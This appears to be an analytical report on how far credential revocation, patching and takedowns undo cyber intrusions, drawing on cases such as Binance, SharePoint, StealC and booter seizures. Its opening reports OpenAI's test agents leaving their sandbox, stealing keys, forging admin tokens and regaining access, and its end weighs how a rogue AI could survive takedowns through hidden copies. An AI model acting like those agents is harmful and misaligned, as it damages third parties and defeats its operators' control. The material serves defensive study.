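Victims can rarely compare their list of compromised credentials with the attacker's own files, but OpenAI later made such a check possible for Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of a break-in it had suffered. OpenAI realized from this reply that its agents were responsible, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

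Hugging Face could not revoke credentials for other companies' services. OpenAI (2026) says the agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. The service or the account's owner had to cut off the agents' access to each account, and OpenAI said it was notifying the services directly.

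### What Hugging Face could not take back

The agents had already copied the data they were after. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, which appeared to contain challenges and solutions from hacking tests. The Cloud Security Alliance says the agents extracted three partial datasets, and OpenAI says they also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

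In one case, the agents encrypted a private archive of test material and posted it in five parts in a public dataset. Writing new tests is the only sure way to make stolen test answers useless.

The agents also obtained Hugging Face signing material, used it to forge a token, and downloaded a 731-megabyte file from a user's private storage with that token. This could have happened even if the user had a strong password and had never leaked a token.

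Hugging Face therefore seems to have cut off nearly all of the agent's access but recovered none of the information it took. This is good evidence that a victim can remove an AI intruder that has administrator rights, though the test may not have been very hard. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the reconstruction, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that it only simulated destructive commands to the company's cloud services. An agent trying to keep its access for months might have spent the weekend hiding ways to get back in.

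### A stolen signing key reopened OpenAI's systems

OpenAI had more trouble than Hugging Face shutting out its own agents. The agents repeatedly broke into Artifactory, a server meant to supply them with software packages. In early July OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access there. On July 5 it took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began blocking the routes they had used. It restarted hacking tests on July 7.

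On July 8 agents started using a different Artifactory server to get information from outside, and by the next night one had reached the internet through another flaw. The July 5 revocation had removed the old credentials but didn't fix this flaw, which OpenAI didn't yet know about.

On July 13 the agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens. Six days later, agents from another internal model, which had not taken part in the theft, found the stolen key and code for forging tokens in a readable part of the server's storage. They made a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. They did not need a hidden program to get in, because anyone who found the key could make a token.

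The break-in on July 19 set off an alert, and OpenAI did much more than revoke keys. In the first hours of July 20, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, shut down six of their programs and disabled 311 software repositories they had used to communicate. OpenAI also began rebuilding the whole group of compromised machines. It could later stop the models and lock away their weights, which an ordinary victim cannot do to an attacker.

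The comparison between the two companies is rough, because OpenAI was running the agents that attacked it and kept starting new ones. But it shows why Hugging Face was right to rebuild machines as well as cancel credentials. An intruder with administrator rights can create accounts that look legitimate and don't depend on stolen credentials.

### A permission that outlasted Binance's shutdown

Wallet permissions are normally a convenience that lets a smart contract (a program on the blockchain) move funds from someone's wallet without a new signature each time. An Ethereum upgrade in May 2025 went further and let an ordinary wallet delegate control to a smart contract (OpenZeppelin, 2026). The delegation stays on the blockchain until the wallet's key signs a change.

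The Binance hackers got one of the exchange's wallets to delegate control to their own contract. Each authorization worked only if it carried the wallet's current transaction number, which kept changing because Binance was using the wallet. Protos reports that the hackers had the wallet's key sign 50 authorizations with different numbers so that one would match. They emptied the wallet less than four minutes after submitting these, according to TRM Labs' timeline, quoted in Live Trading News' *Binance* (2026).

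Suspending withdrawals did not cancel this permission, because a suspension stops Binance's own systems from creating transfers, and the hackers' contract was on Ethereum and did not need them. Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*, which summarizes the exchange's incident report, says that switching off the services for its online wallets did not cancel it either. Binance had to create new transactions to remove the permission.

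Once someone signs a transaction that revokes a permission, Ethereum usually processes it within seconds, and the change then applies everywhere at once. Revoking a web certificate is slow because the update has to reach millions of browsers. Binance was delayed earlier, at the signing step, because it had to develop a special procedure to produce the signature. The permission stayed active for almost four hours.

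Two things may explain this. Exchanges commonly split control of a wallet's key among several machines or people so that no single employee can empty the wallet, but this makes an unusual transaction hard to sign quickly. Binance also needed a signature when it could not trust its own signing system.

The delay probably accounted for fairly little of the total loss, since the hackers had emptied the wallet long before anyone could have removed the permission. The network confirmed the last unauthorized transfer, of 2,961.9 ether (about $7 million at that day's price), at 23:56 UTC. Someone had submitted it earlier, and it had been waiting in the queue. A signed transaction stays valid until the network processes it or the owner uses its number for a different transaction, so even a quick revocation can miss transfers already in the queue.

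### What to revoke when nobody stole the key

About six hours after the theft began, Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* that it had found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. That fits TRM Labs' view that the hackers had taken control of the signing system. Wallets on nine networks, with different kinds of keys, produced valid signatures for the hackers within about half an hour. Stealing that many keys separately would have been much harder than misusing one system that could sign with all of them.

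An ordinary bitcoin or Ethereum address is tied to one key, so an owner whose key has been copied can't simply change it. The owner has to move everything to a new address before the thief takes it, then give the new address to everyone who pays into the old one. If the thief used the signing system without copying the key, the owner can keep the key and cut off access to the system. At Binance, that meant cancelling the employee credentials and software-installation permission the hackers had used, and removing the program they had installed.

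The owner also has to deal with anything the system signed while the hackers were using it. The clearest example is the wallet delegation, which Protos points out was mainly a convenience, since the hackers emptied other Binance wallets with ordinary transfers. Binance needed to remove the delegation because it would have stayed in place even after the signing system was cut off. It also needed to cut off the signing system, since the hackers could otherwise have signed more transfers or restored the delegation.

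Keeping the old keys is safe only if the investigators are right that nobody copied them. Finding no evidence of a leak early in an investigation is much weaker than proving there wasn't one, so a cautious exchange might replace its most valuable wallets anyway.

The Bybit thieves took the money without stealing the exchange's keys. They altered the software of Safe, the company whose wallet Bybit used, so that Bybit's staff approved a transfer they had misunderstood. The hackers removed their code two minutes after the theft. Safe later rebuilt its systems and changed all its credentials, according to CryptoPotato's *CZ Criticizes Safe Wallet’s Post-Mortem on Bybit Hack*. This may have prevented another theft, but it could not undo the transfer that Bybit's staff had already signed.

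### The laptop Binance replaced in June

The first known step toward the Binance theft came in June 2026, when an engineer on the exchange's wallet team was looking for an AI coding tool and installed a tampered program. The security team noticed, replaced the laptop and reset the engineer's credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026). By then the attackers had learned what the engineer's job was and who else worked on the wallets.

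In September the attackers approached another engineer with a fake job offer and infected that person's work computer through a coding test. On October 20 they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over two more machines. One belonged to the engineer from June and held a token that allowed its user to install programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later the attackers used the token to start the theft.

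The June response cut off the attackers' access to the laptop and its passwords, and they apparently needed about four months and a new victim to get back to the same engineer. But revocation could not remove their knowledge of whom to target.

It is hard to tell how much that knowledge helped. People often list their jobs on public websites, and Binance's co-founder Changpeng Zhao said the campaign seemed to have targeted hundreds of employees and systems. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Attackers making that many attempts might eventually have reached the wallet team without the information from June.

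Tokens that expired every day might not have stopped the attackers. They controlled the engineer's computer for nine days, so they could have waited for a fresh token each morning. Requiring a second person to approve new programs on the wallet servers would probably have been a bigger obstacle, since the attackers would have had to deceive or compromise that person too.

### Which access ends and which survives

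Revocation works best against an intruder who has only a copy of a credential, and less well against one who has had time to create new credentials or use the access to take something. The Binance hackers took money within minutes, and OpenAI's agents copied files over a weekend.

| What the intruder has | What revocation does | What defenders may still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A copied password | Blocks new logins within seconds | End sessions that are already open |
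| A signed access token | Stops it when each system gets the cancellation, or at expiry | Find out how the intruder got it |
| A website's private key | Protects only visitors whose browsers check, until the certificate expires | Install a new key and certificate |
| A key that signs tokens | Nothing, if defenders cancel only the tokens | Replace the key on every system that trusts it |
| Use of a signing system | Stops new signatures once the intruder cannot reach the system | Cancel permissions and waiting transactions it has already signed |
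| A wallet permission | Ends it once the network processes the owner's transaction | Make sure the intruder cannot grant it again |
| Accounts or programs the intruder created | Often nothing, because they don't depend on the stolen credential | Find and remove each one, or rebuild the machines |
| Copied files, or knowledge of people and systems | Nothing | Change whatever the information describes, if possible |

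## Whether an emergency patch undoes a break-in

A patch protects systems that haven't been broken into yet, but it doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. An intruder who has left can't use the same flaw again, but may return with a stolen key or through a backdoor (a way in that the intruder set up earlier).

### Backdoors on patched Exchange servers

In January and February 2021, hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers using zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. According to the Justice Department (2021), they read email and installed web shells, small programs that let them send commands to the servers over the internet.

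Microsoft announced the attacks on March 2 and released a patch. Other hacking groups then started using the same flaws. This often happens after a patch, because attackers can find the flaws by comparing the old and new versions of the software. The patch protected owners who installed it immediately from the new groups, but those who waited faced more attackers than before.

Sharma, in *FBI acts to remove backdoors from hacked Microsoft Exchange servers*, credits tools such as Microsoft's one-click fix with helping to protect most of the Exchange servers, including several at small businesses with no security staff. But the patch did not delete the web shells. Many owners removed the shells themselves, clearing thousands of computers, yet hundreds of shells remained on US machines at the end of March. One early group had given each of its shells a different file name and location, which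 probably made them harder to find.

In April, about six weeks after the patch, the FBI got a court's permission to delete that group's remaining shells, which it did by sending a command through each shell. The FBI did not patch the servers or look for other malware. Other attackers could still break into any server whose owner hadn't installed the patch, and the original hackers still had access wherever they had already used the shell to install a second program.

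### SharePoint keys that worked after the patch

SharePoint is Microsoft software for storing and sharing documents. In July 2025 Microsoft patched two flaws in the version that customers run on their own servers. Attackers soon broke in through two related flaws. Cisco Talos' *ToolShell affecting SharePoint servers* (2025) reports that Microsoft's next updates protected servers more fully, which suggests that the first patch was incomplete.

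In an early count, Eye Security scanned more than 8,000 SharePoint servers and found dozens compromised, probably in two waves on July 18 and 19, according to Neowin's *Hackers actively exploiting unpatched Microsoft SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025). At least two groups used the flaws before the new patches came out, and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

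The attackers wanted the servers' machine keys. When a SharePoint server sends someone a web page, it can include a package of data about the page's state, which the browser sends back with the next request. The server uses its machine key to check that nobody has altered the package. An attacker who has the key can forge a package that makes the server run the attacker's code when it unpacks the data. Even a patched server accepts the forged package, because the package carries a valid signature. OpenAI had a similar problem with the signing key its agents stole from Artifactory.

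Eye Security warned that attackers could use the keys later and that "patching alone is not enough", according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025). Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) told customers to install the updates, replace the keys and restart the web server software. *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, went further and advised replacing the keys both before and after the update. The first replacement invalidates keys that attackers already have. The second presumably protects against theft of the new keys before the update is installed.

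Attackers were stealing SharePoint keys again a year later. ComplexDiscovery's *SharePoint attackers are stealing the keys* (2026) describes attacks through four flaws, at least one of which attackers had used before Microsoft patched it. This time CISA told organizations to find and remove anything the intruders had left behind before replacing the keys. Otherwise, malware still on the server could steal the new keys.

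Some intruders are much harder to remove than these. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that spies have installed on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. It routinely survives restarts and standard cleanup, and it has stayed in place for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so they may not be able to tell how the intruder got in or what else to clean when they find it.

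### How fast a patch must spread to stop a worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Research on worms quantifies how fast an attack spreads compared with how fast defenders patch.

On July 19, 2001, the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 web servers in 14 hours, through a flaw that had been public for a month. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described its growth with one equation:

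d*a*/d*t* = *K* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

*a* is the share of vulnerable machines the worm has infected, and *t* is the time in hours. *K* is the number of machines each infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start. The worm spreads faster when more machines are already spreading it (*a*) and more are left to infect (1 − *a*). Growth is therefore exponential at first and slows as the worm runs out of targets.

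For Code Red, *K* was about 1.8, so the number of infected machines doubled roughly every 23 minutes. The worm switched itself off that night and started again on August 1. By then owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines. Because the worm picked addresses at random, fewer of them now led to a vulnerable machine, and *K* had fallen to about 0.7. The number of infected machines still doubled about once an hour.

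Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005), in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, modeled the spread of the patch as well as the worm. They found that the number of machines the worm eventually infects grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patch rate.

In a simplified model, owners continuously patch the machines that are still vulnerable, at a fractional rate *m* per hour. After *t* hours, a share *e*^(−*mt*) of the originally vulnerable machines is left, so the worm's growth rate has dropped from *K* to *K* × *e*^(−*mt*). Adding up that rate over all time gives *K*/*m*, so one infected machine eventually becomes about *e*^(*K*/*m*) machines, as long as that is a small part of the total.

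With *K* at 1.8, one infected machine becomes about three if the average machine gets the patch in 33 minutes. It becomes about 150 if patching takes five times as long, about 2 hours and 47 minutes, and about 22,000 if patching takes ten times as long. Each hour before patching starts multiplies these infection counts by about six.

Code Red's victims patched far more slowly than this, fixing a little over half the machines in 11 days. That makes *K*/*m* about 500, so patching had practically no effect on the first outbreak. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reported that thousands of machines were still unpatched after six weeks. It concluded that patches were too slow to stop a fast worm and that networks would have to block it first.

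Researchers simulated two ways of blocking a worm, counting a response as successful if the worm infected no more than 1 percent of vulnerable machines within 24 hours. The first method, blocking all traffic from each machine known to be infected, had to react within 20 minutes. A simulated infected machine took about that long to find one victim, so a faster response stopped most machines before they could infect another. The second method blocks any message containing the worm's code. Defenders had about two hours to respond this way because, once they have identified the code, they can block every copy at once.

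For a worm that tried addresses 100 times as fast as Code Red, even the second method had to work within about two minutes. These figures also depend on every network taking part. When only the 100 largest networks did, a worm ten times as fast as Code Red reached at least 18 percent of vulnerable machines, however quickly those networks reacted, because it spread through a few connections that bypassed them.

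A patch can also fail to undo a break-in because the worm may have left behind something the patch doesn't remove. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw in August 2001, installed a backdoor on the machines it infected. In September a worm called Nimda spread partly by looking for those backdoors. A machine whose owner had patched the flaw without removing the backdoor was still open to Nimda. Nimda also spread by email, through shared folders and through web pages, so no single patch could have stopped it.

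Self-copying AI agents could spread about as fast as Code Red, which initially needed about 33 minutes per victim. In tests by Air and colleagues, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, though the targets were easy. An agent that could find a new flaw whenever defenders fixed the old one would be harder to stop than Code Red, because patching one flaw would protect only the machines that had no other flaw it could use.

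### Attackers now start before the patch exists

Mandiant measures the time from a patch's release to attackers' first use of the flaw it fixes. Help Net Security reports an average of 63 days for 2018. The estimate for 2025 is −7 days, meaning that attackers first used the flaw, on average, a week before the patch came out. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication until CISA adds it to its list of known exploited flaws.

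Patching has slowed. SecurityWeek (2026) gives figures from Verizon's annual data breach report. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes data that the security company Qualys supplied for that report. Qualys counts instances, so one flaw on 1,000 machines counts 1,000 times.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to first attack | −1 day | −7 days | Help Net Security |
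| Median time from publication to CISA's list | 8.5 days | 5.0 days | Rapid7 |
| Median time to patch a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days | SecurityWeek |
| Share of flaws on CISA's list that organizations patched | 38% | 26% | SecurityWeek |
| Share of instances still open 28 days after CISA lists the flaw | 27% | 35% | Abbasi |

The last two rows differ, probably because Verizon counts a flaw as patched only when an organization has fixed it on all its machines. In 2025, organizations had closed 65 percent of instances within 28 days but patched only 26 percent of the flaws. The share of flaws patched may be the better measure for keeping intruders out, because an attacker may need only one unpatched machine.

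Organizations fixed nearly 60 percent more instances within 28 days in 2025 than in 2024, but these made up a smaller share of the total. The number of instances in Qualys' data rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year. Applying the shares in the table to those totals gives about 216 million instances fixed within 28 days in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025.

Abbasi concludes that only automatic patching can close the gap. Qualys sells software for finding and fixing flaws, and its figures don't test whether automation would work. The worm research gives some independent support, since people are unlikely to patch most of the world's vulnerable machines by hand within hours.

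The negative time to exploit, though alarming, covers only flaws that attackers used. Rapid7 counted 146 new serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 but still only about 0.8 percent of those disclosed. Defenders can therefore do fairly well if they can tell which flaws to fix first, but that isn't easy. Microsoft gave one of the SharePoint flaws of July 2026 a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, although attackers were already using it. The US standards agency NIST scored it 9.8.

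If attackers are a week ahead of the patch, owners should start looking for intruders when it is released, as well as installing it. ComplexDiscovery reports that, for the most dangerous flaws, CISA now requires US federal agencies to check whether anyone has already broken in, and agencies may have only three days to fix the flaws. The rule does not bind private companies.

### Project Glasswing and the flaws nobody has fixed

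In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them without human help. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft early access to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Within about a month, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* (2026).

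Some partners quickly fixed the flaws they found. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a previous version. Mozilla controls its own code and has paid staff to repair it.

Progress was slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws it had reported to them. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company called the gap between finding flaws and fixing them a major challenge for cybersecurity.

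By November the gap between findings and fixes was much larger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 had been fixed. Over the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to it.

These numbers make the project look worse than it is. Anthropic had not yet reported most of its findings, so maintainers couldn't fix them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the ledger lists roughly 5,000 flaws that Anthropic had reported, which would make the fixed share about 4 percent. VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the 217 fixes in the ledger. That count also can't include all of the partners' work, since Mozilla alone fixed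 more than 217 flaws.

Still, progress depends on how fast people can check possible flaws. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. It began offering maintainers a scanner whose results they check themselves, which shifts the checking to them without reducing it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. He had to check 19 that turned out to describe no vulnerability, and another six described minor ones. Results for one project may not be typical.

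VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws, and argues that the danger was overstated. That may be right, or maintainers may have fixed some of these flaws before attackers found them, which was the project's aim. The count also excludes the thousands of findings that remain secret, which are dangerous if attackers with similar AI models can find them independently. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, so other people may already be finding many of the same flaws.

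Once a maintainer has written a patch, every user still has to install it. Microsoft patched 622 flaws on a single day in July 2026, breaking a record it had set a month earlier. Installing patches quickly also has risks, because a faulty update can break the system it is supposed to protect. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, warned in August that faster patching could cause disruption if firms can't test changes safely, according to *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026).

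AI can also speed up repairs. Techzine reports that customers used Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells to businesses, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is nearly ten times as many fixes as the ledger listed after seven months, probably partly because a business repairing its own code doesn't have to persuade an outside volunteer that the flaw is real.

### AI-assisted attacks that need no software flaw

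In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. The attackers used free tools such as ARTEX, which developers had built to help companies test their own defenses. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the tools search the internet for exposed systems and quickly try lists of weak passwords. Within minutes, they can find a weakness that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

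The attacks the NCSC had seen relied on default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weak controls on the interfaces programs use to exchange data. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the agents used neither new nor known software flaws. A patch does not fix a guessable password, so faster patching would not have stopped these attacks. Taking unnecessary systems off the internet, requiring strong logins and limiting repeated requests would have stopped many of them.

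That advice could become less adequate as the models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Both broke in on every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the test did not show whether they could evade a capable security team.

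The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, responded by advising organizations to deal with flaws within hours, not days. The median organization in Verizon's data took 43 days. Haigh also told them to prepare to isolate and restore compromised systems while keeping essential services running.

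## Whether seized servers and networks stay down

Revoking keys and installing patches change the victim's systems, while a takedown targets the attacker's own servers, domains and accounts. Criminals have usually rebuilt these, sometimes within a day, but some rebuilt operations had far fewer customers or much less income than before.

### What a takedown removes

Malware usually gets its instructions from a control server, which it often finds through a domain name written into its code. With a court order, police can have the domain redirected to their own server, so infected machines contact them instead of the criminals. They can also have a hosting company switch off the control servers or a cloud provider close an account. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized a cloud account that hosted the systems behind alleged money-laundering services of the Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate.

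In 2017 PayPal cut off payments to websites that sell cyberattacks by closing their accounts. The sites' revenue fell sharply and they switched to cryptocurrency, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025).

Seizing servers and networks does not take away the people running the operation, their code or the money they have already moved. The malware also stays on infected computers unless someone removes it, and another criminal may be able to take control of them. Millions of machines still had the Conficker worm years after defenders took over the domains it used.

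### Four networks that came back

| Network | What criminals used it for | Takedown | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | Selling access to infected computers | January 2021 | November 2021 |
| LockBit | Locking victims' files for ransom | February 2024 | Within a week |
| Lumma Stealer | Stealing passwords | May 2025 | Within weeks |
| StealC | Stealing passwords | June 2026 | Before November 2026, when police hit it again |

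The Emotet takedown was unusually thorough. Police used the seized servers to send infected computers an update that removed the malware in April 2021. But they had not cleaned up the computers infected by Emotet's partners. The operators of one partner network, TrickBot, then installed a new version of Emotet on machines they controlled.

LockBit's developers rent their ransomware to other criminals for a share of the ransoms. In Operation Cronos, agencies from 12 countries seized the group's servers and got into its internal systems. LockBit soon relaunched, but its revenue fell by almost 80 percent, according to a Chainalysis report cited in *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025).

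In May 2025 someone hacked the new LockBit platform and published its database. It listed 75 users, 62 of whom LockBit had labeled newbies. Castaño and colleagues compared the usernames with an earlier leak and concluded that at least seven members had probably stayed on from the old platform. The number may be higher, because criminals can change their usernames. Still, LockBit seems to have lost many experienced affiliates, who had good reason to avoid a group whose records police had read. Some may have joined other ransomware gangs, in which case the 80 percent fall overstates the benefit to victims. LockBit released another version of its software in September 2025.

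The Justice Department seized two of Lumma's domains, and Lumma's operators announced three new ones the next day. The department seized those a day later, but Lumma was active again that summer. It declined in the autumn, after someone published personal details of the people said to run it, and many customers moved to rivals such as StealC.

Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against malware, began in 2024, and StealC was one of its targets. In June 2026 police and companies acted against 326 servers and 142 domains used by StealC and Amadey, a program that often installs StealC. They also froze more than €41 million in crypto, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026).

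Many computers infected with StealC or Amadey probably stayed infected after the takedown. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* (2026) reports that Microsoft had linked the two programs to more than 140,000 infected machines in the first half of May. Microsoft identified about 18,000 victim computers and cut off the criminals' control of them. That is about 13 percent of the infected machines, if the two counts are comparable.

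StealC's operators changed their setup and started again. Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame* (2026) reports that much of the new network ran at Virtualine, a "bulletproof" host (one that tolerates criminal customers). Police shut down Virtualine in late October and took down 102 StealC servers in the second week of November.

The November action involved no arrests, charges or crypto seizures (Martin, 2026, *European authorities take down StealC malware servers for second time this year*), so the operators may well rebuild again. Carsten Meywirth, head of cybercrime at Germany's federal police, said anyone who rebuilds "leaves new leads that we will pursue". Researchers had already found some ways to follow such leads. They exploited a flaw in StealC's control software and built a program that posed as an infected computer, so they could see what the operators sent to real victims.

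In the November operation, which also targeted two other kinds of malware, police found copies of about 6.4 million stolen logins from more than 40,000 victims. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports that some of this data will go to services that notify victims, who can then change their passwords. Changing passwords leaves thieves with fewer usable logins even if StealC returns, though buyers may have used many of the logins already.

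German authorities say Operation Endgame has neutralized 17 kinds of malware since 2024, with 47 arrest warrants and more than €270 million seized or frozen. These totals are better evidence of how much police have done than of how much has lasted. The 17 may include some that came back, as StealC did, and the number of warrants doesn't show how many people were arrested.

### What happened after police seized 48 attack-for-hire sites

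The best measurements come from police action against booters, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks through subscriptions starting at a few dollars a month. These attacks flood a victim's connection with so much traffic that it stops working.

Vu and colleagues worked with the police, checked every active booter weekly and watched the sites' Telegram channels for new addresses. They also hosted the warning page that visitors to seized sites saw, so they could count the visits. They measured attacks using four separate sets of records covering two years.

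In the first wave, on December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-three of these booters never returned, and the other 25 came back after a median of 19 hours offline.

The second wave, on May 5, 2023, hit 11 booters, including nine that police had already seized once. All 11 came back, after a median of 42 hours. They were offline for longer than after the first wave, but the median time they took to set up a new domain after buying it fell from eight hours to two. The operators had also begun moving away from American companies. The share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88 percent in the first wave to 69 percent in the second.

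Most returning sites used nearly the same name as before, but the new domains drew only about 5,000 visits a day in total, compared with 20,000 to 25,000 for the seized ones before the first wave. This may be partly because customers couldn't find them. A major booter directory had shut down, and three-quarters of visitors to the seized sites, counted by IP address, went to only one, so many may not have known of another.

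Attacks fell after the first wave in all four sets of records. The percentages in the table below are calculated from the study's statistical models, which adjust for season and longer-term trend.

| Who counted the attacks | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Estimated effect of the first wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy machines | 45,000 | 25,000 | −39% |
| AmpPot, another such network | 80,000 | 40,000 | −43% |
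| Netscout, a network security company (only the type of attack most associated with booters) | 100,000 | 70,000 | −16% |
| The booters themselves | 55 million | 45 million | −13% |

The takedowns reduced attacks for about six weeks at most. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four sets of records. The first wave's effect may be smaller than it looks, because attacks often decrease around Christmas. Two of the four sets showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown.

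The seized sites never regained their old traffic, so other suppliers must account for much of the recovery. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and new small sites opened. The takedown therefore did lasting damage to many sellers but hurt the market as a whole only briefly.

An earlier takedown of 15 booters, in December 2018, had a similarly short effect. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that one seized booter had a new domain among the world's million most popular sites three days later.

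The campaign of 2022 and 2023 may have had slower effects that attack counts don't capture. Britain's National Crime Agency ran fake booters that warned people who signed up. Visits to these sites faded after about a week, but on a large hacking forum, users talked more about the risk of arrest than they had five years earlier. Some operators sold their code or looked for ordinary programming work.

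### The FaceStealer seizure

It is too early to tell whether the US action against FaceStealer in November 2026 has reduced thefts. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) reports that the hackers secretly recorded victims during fake video calls. They then hijacked a victim's messaging account, invited that person's contacts to another call and played the recording to make the call look real. Each theft therefore gave them a recording, a contact list and an account to use in the next one.

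The government seized more than 900 of these recordings along with the cloud infrastructure. The loss should slow the hackers if they have no other copies, but videos are easy to copy. They have also begun using public photos to make deepfakes of well-known people in the crypto industry, which doesn't require a previous victim. Tom's Hardware's *FBI disrupts North Korean FaceStealer campaign behind $5 billion Binance hack* predicts that the campaign will continue. It also links the campaign to the Binance theft, whereas the Los Angeles Times' *FBI disrupts crypto theft scheme by North Korean hacking group* (2026) attributes the two to different North Korean groups.

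Any effect on thefts will take time to show, because in several cases the hackers infected a computer and then waited months, or even more than a year, for the victim's crypto balance to grow. Thefts from computers infected before the seizure could therefore continue through much of 2027, unless the owners remove the malware and replace any stolen keys.

The scheme took in $400 million over 18 months, or about $22 million a month. If its income stayed well below that for a year, that would be fairly good evidence that the seizure worked. A few months of low income would be much weaker evidence, because income from large thefts is irregular.

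### What would be different about a rogue AI

A rogue AI would be easier to hurt through its hardware than a booter or a password thief. A booter operator can replace a seized domain in hours for a few dollars, but a large rogue AI population would need data center chips, which are expensive to replace. Cloud companies could close its accounts, and police could confiscate machines they had found. This advantage depends on finding the hardware, and METR argued in 2024 that authorities could not locate enough of the small, hidden clusters a rogue AI population could use.

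Seizing machines could also achieve more against a rogue AI than against human attackers. When police take LockBit's servers, its developers can still build new ones. A rogue AI's knowledge is in its weights and stored files, so defenders who seized every machine holding a copy would remove the operator as well as the equipment.

But one missed copy would be enough to preserve the AI. Running the model takes powerful chips, but storing it takes only disk space, so a copy could sit unused on an ordinary server for months and then start again on new hardware. A takedown is therefore much better at reducing what a rogue AI can do than at eliminating the AI.

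Some of the most lasting effects on criminals might not carry over to a rogue AI. Booters lost visitors, LockBit apparently lost experienced affiliates, and several criminals seem to have quit because they feared arrest. A rogue AI that stole money directly would have no customers to lose, and it might not respond to threats at all. Any people who rented machines to it or ran companies for it could still be scared off.

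There may also be no control server to seize. If an AI sent its instructions through public online services, as the Hugging Face agent did, defenders could easily close one of its accounts, but shutting down a whole service would harm many legitimate users.

### RAND's options of last resort

If a rogue AI had already spread around the world, governments might consider much more drastic measures than closing accounts. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three such measures for RAND, a US research organization. Vermeer assumes the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat, and covers only options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly by itself.

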